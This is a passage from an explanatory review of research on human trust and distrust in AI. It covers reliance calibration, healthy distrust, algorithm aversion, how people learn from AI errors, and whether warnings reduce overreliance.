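| Final answers that are right | 84% | 78.4% | 78.4% |

Even Mara looks trusting in the first row, because she and the AI would have agreed on 56% of the traces anyway. The first two rows also don't distinguish Tom from the ideal decision-maker. The relative measures do, but they don't show what score to aim for. Mara has a higher relative self-reliance than the ideal decision-maker but gets fewer traces right. The ideal figure is only 50% because nobody can tell which of the AI's answers on clean recordings are wrong, so the best policy is to accept them all.

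None of the formulas that Raees and Papangelis list weights errors by the harm they do, so good judgment could look like under-reliance. Mara overruled the AI on 84 clean recordings. Suppose that each time the AI said the rhythm was normal and she suspected it was irregular. The AI was right about 70 and wrong about 14, so by overruling it she got 56 fewer answers right, which is her whole shortfall of 5.6 points. But if missing an irregular rhythm is more than five times as bad as raising a false alarm, the 14 irregular rhythms she caught outweigh the 70 false alarms. Guo and colleagues' framework can allow for this because researchers can choose how heavily to penalize each kind of error, though they first have to find out how much harm each kind does.

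The people in these experiments may also not represent professionals. In 20 of the 22, they were novices, mostly recruited online, and many did tasks unrelated to their expertise.

Chatbots make all these measures harder to apply. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a chatbot's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. If a chatbot names the right drug and the wrong dose, a nurse who accepts the drug and corrects the dose has relied on it appropriately, but a measure that records only acceptance or rejection cannot record what she did.

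### Decisions without an answer key

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think that researchers apply calibration to many decisions it doesn't suit. They imagine a hiker at a foggy fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the AI's answer was well placed, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about, and perhaps she should have waited or turned back.

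Benk and Sokol argue that calibration works only for "small-world" problems, in which people know the options, the possible outcomes and their own goals. They make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker, who needs to know how good or bad each outcome would be.

One could reply that the recommendation was bad advice because the hiker wanted to get home unhurt, so a proper score would have counted it as an error. This reply works when people know their goals in advance. But people often work out what they want while they are deciding, and a conversation with an AI can change what they want. The criticism therefore matters much more for someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a career than for a trainee reading heart traces. The patient considering a blood thinner is in between, since she may not know how much she minds a bleed compared with a stroke until she has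 talked it over.

### Healthy distrust

Paaßen and colleagues argue that trust should not be judged by calibration alone, even when a system works exactly as intended. They imagine a health insurer that uses an AI to score each customer's risk of future illness, and raises the premium or refuses cover when the score is high. Independent agencies have certified the system. A customer might still have good reason to distrust it, because the company makes money by overestimating risk, because she can't see how the scoring works, or because she thinks no machine should make such a decision. They call this *healthy distrust*. It is distrust of a particular use of AI by a particular organisation, and they think it can be justified even if the company doesn't overcharge anyone.

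*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) cites psychological research suggesting that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, which a person can have at the same time. Its example is someone who uses an AI but double-checks certain information. A questionnaire with a single scale from distrust to trust would put this person in the middle, with people who have no opinion. The paper reports that only 14% of studies on appropriate trust in AI consider distrust.

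Some of this coexistence may just be trust in one thing and distrust of another. Paaßen and colleagues mention people who trust a system on the tasks it was trained for and distrust it on others, which Lee and See would describe as trust with high functional specificity. The insurance customer is a better example of trust and distrust coexisting, because she can be confident that the score is accurate and still be wary of it.

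A distrustful mindset also has mixed results. Paaßen and colleagues describe experiments in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies fail. But they also cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo's warning that distrust makes people reject correct information as well as false information. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, telling people to stay sceptical made them perform worse.

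### Conflicting interests as evidence

A defender of calibration can reply that a conflict of interest is evidence about which errors to expect. Lee and See already include a system's purpose among the grounds for trusting it, and they count whether someone has a motive to lie as part of purpose.

Suppose 100 of an insurer's 1,000 customers are actually at high risk, and the AI misclassifies 50 customers in total. If it errs equally in both directions, it gives 25 low-risk customers a high score and 25 high-risk customers a low one. Then 25% of the 100 high scores are wrong. If the company has tuned the system in its own favour, it might instead give 45 low-risk customers a high score and only 5 high-risk customers a low one. The overall error rate is still 5%, but 32% of the high scores are wrong and fewer than 1% of the low ones. A customer who knows about the incentive should be more willing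 to challenge a high score and can accept a low one.

A certificate that gave only the 5% would not show this. If the certifying agency counted the errors in each direction and found them balanced, the company's incentive would be a much weaker reason to doubt the current system, though the customer might still worry about the next update.

The reply works well for the heart patient who learns that the drug's manufacturer owns the AI. She should be more suspicious of advice to take the drug than of advice to stop it, and once she has allowed for the possible bias, a more accurate system is better for her.

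It works less well for the insurance customer, because a correct score can hurt her too. If she is likely to fall ill, she pays more because the system is accurate. One could still call her wariness calibrated, since Lee and See define trust by whether something helps a person achieve her goals, and the score isn't there to help her. But then neither the system's error rate nor the usual measures of reliance can show whether she is as wary as she should be.

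She also has no choice about whether to rely on the score, so a reliance threshold is no use to her. She can appeal, look for another insurer or campaign for a change in the law, but all of these take time and money. Paaßen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann: people take a risk when the possible damage follows from their own decision, and face a danger when it comes from outside. The insurer takes a risk by using the AI, while its customers face a danger. Paaßen and colleagues acknowledge that many people aren't in a position to act on their distrust, and that someone applying for welfare may have to accept a result she distrusts.

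A weakness of healthy distrust is that it is hard to say when it should end. Paaßen and colleagues describe it as partly a feeling that something isn't right, and they concede that it could keep people from using helpful systems. They consider the delay worthwhile because of past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. They expect the distrust to have some basis, such as experience with the kind of diagnosis an AI is making or reports that a system is biased, but they don't say when an organisation has done enough to address the distrust.

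An audit that counts the insurer's errors in each direction could show that the customer is wrong to think its scores are too high. But no audit can answer her if she objects to anyone paying more for being likely to fall ill, and a more accurate system would give her more reason to object because it would tie prices more closely to the risk of illness.

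## How people's trust responds to AI errors

Unlike the insurance customer, the heart patient is wary for a simple reason, which is that the AI might be wrong and a mistake could hurt her. If wariness of this kind is rational caution, it should respond to the facts in three ways:

- It should grow when accepting a wrong output becomes more costly compared with rejecting a right one.
- It should shrink when people get good evidence that the system is reliable, and grow when they get evidence that it isn't.
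- It should disappear when people know that the AI does better than the alternative and that a mistake by either would cost the same.

### Choosing the worse forecaster

The best-known evidence against distrust is a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, which coined the term "algorithm aversion". They rewarded people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between an algorithm and a human forecaster. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes their main finding, that people who had seen the algorithm err were less confident in it and less likely to choose it over an inferior human. In one task, the human forecasters' error was nearly twice the algorithm's. Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, describes the same distrust in people who had seen algorithms outperform humans.

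Unequal costs can't explain this choice, because participants lost the same amount from an error of a given size whoever made it. Higher stakes then only strengthen the argument for choosing the more accurate forecaster.

Losing some confidence after an error is reasonable for anyone who had expected fewer errors. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine never errs. People who have it take any error by a machine as a sign of a fundamental fault, but attribute a human's error to circumstances. Their reasoning would be valid if working algorithms never erred and broken ones often did, because a single error would then prove that an algorithm was broken. But even a working algorithm can't forecast next quarter's sales perfectly, and people who have watched it outperform a human already have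 evidence of which is more accurate.

Some of what researchers call algorithm aversion is easier to defend. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some scholars use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably better, while others use it for any basic disapproval of an algorithm that may be better. Under the wider definition, the heart patient could count as averse for refusing a system when nobody had told her its error rate.

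### The appeal of a perfect forecast

In later experiments that Chicago Booth describes, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found that people have "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error". The difference between a perfect forecast and one off by two feels larger than the difference between forecasts off by 10 and by 12. People therefore like forecasters who are sometimes exactly right, even if they are sometimes badly wrong.

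Suppose, for example, that a person's displeasure equals the square root of a forecast's error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 causes a displeasure of 2. A human who is perfect half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but causes an average displeasure of only 1.6. This person will choose the human even when they know that the algorithm is more accurate on average.

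Dietvorst and Bharti found that participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. Participants also became more likely to choose their own predictions over the algorithm's as the task became less predictable, although the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. This held even for people who recognised that the algorithm did better on average.

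A preference for perfect forecasts makes sense in a contest that pays only for an exact answer, but in medicine it is nearly the opposite of caution. A slightly wrong dose usually does no harm and a badly wrong one can kill, so a careful patient should worry most about large errors. A patient with diminishing sensitivity to error would accept a higher risk of a terrible error for a better chance of a perfect dose. If she said she chose the human because a mistake could kill her, that would be a reason to choose the algorithm.

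Dietvorst suggests that people may be more forgiving of systems that learn, because they can imagine such a system becoming nearly perfect.

### Overriding an algorithm to look skilled

People can also reject an algorithm's advice without distrusting it. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who predicts one of two outcomes after seeing an algorithm's forecast. Her manager later compares both forecasts with the outcome to judge her skill. Skilled workers predict more accurately than the algorithm, unskilled workers predict less accurately, and all workers know their own skill level.

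The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own judgment and unskilled ones copied the algorithm. But then only skilled workers would override it, so anyone could appear skilled by doing so. Unskilled workers therefore sometimes override it.

Suppose that half of the workers are skilled, and that skilled workers are right 90% of the time, the algorithm 80% and unskilled workers 60%. Weitzner's model implies that unskilled workers override the algorithm in about 55% of the cases where they disagree with it, although they are right in only 27% of all disagreements. Their final forecasts are right about 69% of the time, compared with 80% if they had copied the algorithm. The workforce overall is right 79.5% of the time, so the firm would do slightly better with the algorithm alone.

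The unskilled worker is acting rationally, but she leaves her employer worse off. Her overrides are not a sign of distrust, because she knows that the algorithm is better than she is. Weitzner cites research in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. This fits the model, but the judges may simply have been wrong. The fear of looking unskilled has some basis, since another study found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations.

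This incentive exists only because the manager can see what the algorithm forecast. If the manager saw only the worker's forecast and the outcome, he would have to judge the worker by accuracy, and an unskilled worker would do best by copying the algorithm. The model explains less about Dietvorst's participants, who had no job to protect.

### How fast people learn from errors

Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concludes that people have no general tendency to avoid algorithms or to defer to them. They may underuse a helpful system because they can't see how it works, want to keep control or distrust the institution behind it. They may also follow a poor system, or delegate to one to avoid responsibility. Irlenbusch counts rejecting a useful AI as under-reliance only when there is credible evidence that it performs well, and notes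 that some refusals express principles about agency and dignity.

Several recent experiments suggest that people react too little to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth. Average bids were 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

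If the tool went on succeeding at the same rates, the chance would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. That is a drop of 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted that they could write good ones. But if they gave themselves a 60% chance of doing so, a fair bid would be 27 cents after one error and only 15 cents after five.

Biswas and colleagues measured this kind of under-reaction directly. Their 240 participants used an AI assistant that was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Before each task, they said how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. The researchers used these statements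 to calculate how much each person should have learned from each result.

In the experiment, people revised their estimates about half as much as they should have. Suppose someone thinks the AI has a 60% chance of being right, and holds this view as firmly as if she had seen nine answers. After a wrong answer, she should lower her estimate to 54%, but at the experiment's rate she would lower it only to about 57%. She would be equally slow to regain confidence after a run of right answers, so both unjustified trust and unjustified distrust would last too long.

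Participants' estimates also partly carried over between tasks. Each extra 10 points in someone's estimate at the end of one task went with about 3 extra points at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they think a rational user would start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict, because participants didn't know the researchers had set the accuracy levels separately, and an assistant that keeps making grammatical mistakes may well be a poor travel planner too.

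People learn well when they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was more numerous. The colours were equally numerous, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. Participants found out after each judgment whether they had been correct.

One group worked with an overconfident AI, and the best rule was to believe it only when its stated confidence was above 75%. This group judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. With an underconfident AI, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%. A perfect judge would have reached 97%.

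Another group had an AI that was more likely to be right when it expressed low confidence. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but late in the experiment 44% of the group had still not learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Most of those who hadn't learned it ended up ignoring the AI's confidence, which is reasonable when one doesn't understand the signal.

So distrust does respond to evidence, though often slowly. Li and Steyvers gave people 50 clear results in about nine minutes, while the heart patient might wait years to find out whether one recommendation was right.

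### Severe errors and late errors

Caution should also depend on how bad the errors are. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people an AI that classified 14 images. Participants imagined being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Most saw the AI make one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless, and the rest saw none. The mistake was either severe or minor, and came at the beginning, the end or a random point.

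On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.03 in the groups with severe mistakes and 3.27 in those with minor ones. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Lower trust after severe mistakes is rational, because two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm.

The effect of an error's timing on trust is harder to justify. When a severe mistake came last, trust fell to 2.72, the lowest of any combination. Thirteen right answers and one wrong one are the same evidence in any order, unless the system might have changed along the way. A software update could change it, but a change within a 14-minute session is unlikely. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect by arranging a system's outputs to end on a success.

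The effect of timing needs confirmation, since each of the 16 combinations had only about 23 participants. The evidence that a late mistake did more damage if it was severe also weakened (p = .08) when the researchers left out people who had seen no mistakes.

The experiment by Freel and colleagues is good evidence that people respond to the severity of a mistake they have seen, but weak evidence that a dangerous setting makes them more cautious. Compared with seeing no mistake, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media one. The researchers also conclude that people are less forgiving in military settings, but their main analysis found no significant effect of the setting. Only the drop in the military setting was statistically significant, which doesn't show that the two drops differ from each other.

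### Statistical literacy and the stakes

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on how stakes affect trust. In the study, 1,921 people in 20 countries took a 14-question statistics test and read 12 imaginary scenarios. Six scenarios had low stakes, such as an app that recommends restaurants or music, and six had high stakes, such as software that shortlists job candidates, advises a court or controls a car's brakes. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust each algorithm and recommend it to others.

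People trusted algorithms less when the stakes were high, and the difference was much larger among those who did well on the test. According to the researchers' statistical model, someone who got every question right would rate the high-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points lower than someone who got none right, and the low-stakes algorithms about 0.6 points higher. The gap between low and high stakes would therefore grow from about 0.25 points to about 1.5. (These figures are for scenarios with a sentence about the algorithm's method. Without that sentence, the gap would grow only to about 1.1.)

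In this study, people who knew more statistics were more distrustful of algorithms when the stakes were high, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the distrust came merely from ignorance of how algorithms work. The same people were more trusting of algorithms about restaurants, so they weren't simply hostile to them. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues suggest that statistically literate people understand that a model with high average accuracy can still fail in critical individual cases. These findings are probably the best evidence that some distrust is reasoned.

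The study doesn't show that participants were right to distrust the high-stakes algorithms. The scenarios gave no error rates for the algorithms or for the recruiters and judges who would otherwise decide. If the human would make the same mistakes more often, high stakes are a reason to prefer the algorithm. The researchers also didn't ask participants to explain their answers. Five of the six high-stakes algorithms judged or ranked people, and none of the low-stakes ones did, so a belief that software is bad at judging people, or shouldn't judge them, could produce the same pattern. The participants were mostly young people recruited through social media, and they faced no consequences for their answers.

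Trust also rose with self-rated familiarity with algorithms, data and AI, by about half a point for each extra point on the familiarity scale, which ran from 0 to 5. Familiarity might make people trust algorithms, or people who trust algorithms might use them more and so become more familiar with them.

### Experts with AI teammates

Skilled people who can judge an answer for themselves seem to misplace their trust less often. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams over 24 games, with two AI teammates per team. For some questions, the humans agreed on an answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and explanation before giving a final answer. The humans' initial answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI's 59%, and the final answers 82%.

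When the humans were wrong at first and could have adopted a right answer from an AI, they failed to do so 3.9% of the time. When they were right at first, they switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. Both figures are low, but the setting made good choices easier. In about half of all cases the humans had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. Trivia players can also often recognise a right answer they couldn't recall, whereas patients usually can't recognise the right answer to a question about a drug.

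Teams did much worse when one AI agreed with their wrong answer, failing to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But the teams may have been partly following a sensible rule, since an answer supported by two of three sources is usually more likely to be right than an answer from only one. The researchers looked only at cases in which the shared answer was wrong, which are the cases in which this rule fails. To show bias, they would also need to know how often such shared answers were right.

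When teams relied on the AIs' confidence scores to revise an answer, they were right only 52% of the time. But with experience, teams got better at choosing between the two AIs when they disagreed, and their success rate rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

In another part of the game, an AI could answer before any human, and a wrong answer could lose points. Teams could prevent this by muting an AI, but they had to decide without knowing what it would say next. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their AIs left active. Together, the teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Compared with someone who knew every answer in advance, they muted too late 73% of the time, but a team has to see an AI make a few mistakes before it has any evidence for muting it.

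### What warnings do

In some experiments, the main problem is too little distrust. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to play clinicians diagnosing an imaginary disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on all ten that had one particular mixture. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often people misjudged samples with the mixture that the AI got wrong.

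| Participants | Message about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 198 adults online | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 243 adults online | No warning | 35% | 24% |
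| | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | Same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

There is only weak evidence that people irrationally react differently to "80% correct" and "20% wrong", which mean the same thing. Vicente and Matute conclude from the students' results that emphasising errors works better, but the difference between the groups given these two wordings was not statistically significant. They also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song that found no difference between the wordings.

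The general warning helped in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second while the AI was on. Even with the warning, people in the second experiment made eight times as many errors on these samples as those who worked alone. The task was easy and they could see the right answer for themselves, but they deferred to a system they could have overruled, as the Greek teachers did when they left harsh grades uncorrected.

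More than 80% of the people the AI helped in the last experiment also said they had noticed it made mistakes. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. But this estimate of the overall error rate was not enough to make them check the samples that mattered. A warning that told people little new could still sometimes help, perhaps because it reminded them to look.

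The students who received accuracy information did about as well as the others on samples that the AI got right, so the information didn't lead them to reject good advice. It might do so in a harder task, where people are less able to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

### Which patterns pass the test

| Pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| Trusting an AI less after a severe error than after a minor one | Passes |
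| Learning to discount an overconfident AI | Passes |
| Distinguishing more between low and high stakes when one knows more statistics | Fits rational caution, though nobody measured whether the distrust was correct |
| Changing one's estimate of an AI in the right direction but too slowly | Passes in part |
| Trusting an AI less because its one error came last | Fails, unless the system may have changed |
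| Choosing a human forecaster after seeing an algorithm do better | Fails |
| Preferring a better chance of perfection to a smaller average error | Fails when each unit of error costs the same |
| Overriding a better algorithm to look skilled | Rational for the worker, but not a form of distrust |
| Accepting a wrong recommendation when the right answer is in plain view | Fails, through too little caution |

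In the 2015 experiments, distrust was most clearly mistaken among people who had seen how well both the algorithm and the human performed. The heart patient has seen neither the AI's record nor her cardiologist's, so those experiments don't show that her refusal is a bias. Her refusal would be algorithm aversion if she had seen that the AI's record was better and its mistakes were no more harmful, and still gave the risk of error as her reason.
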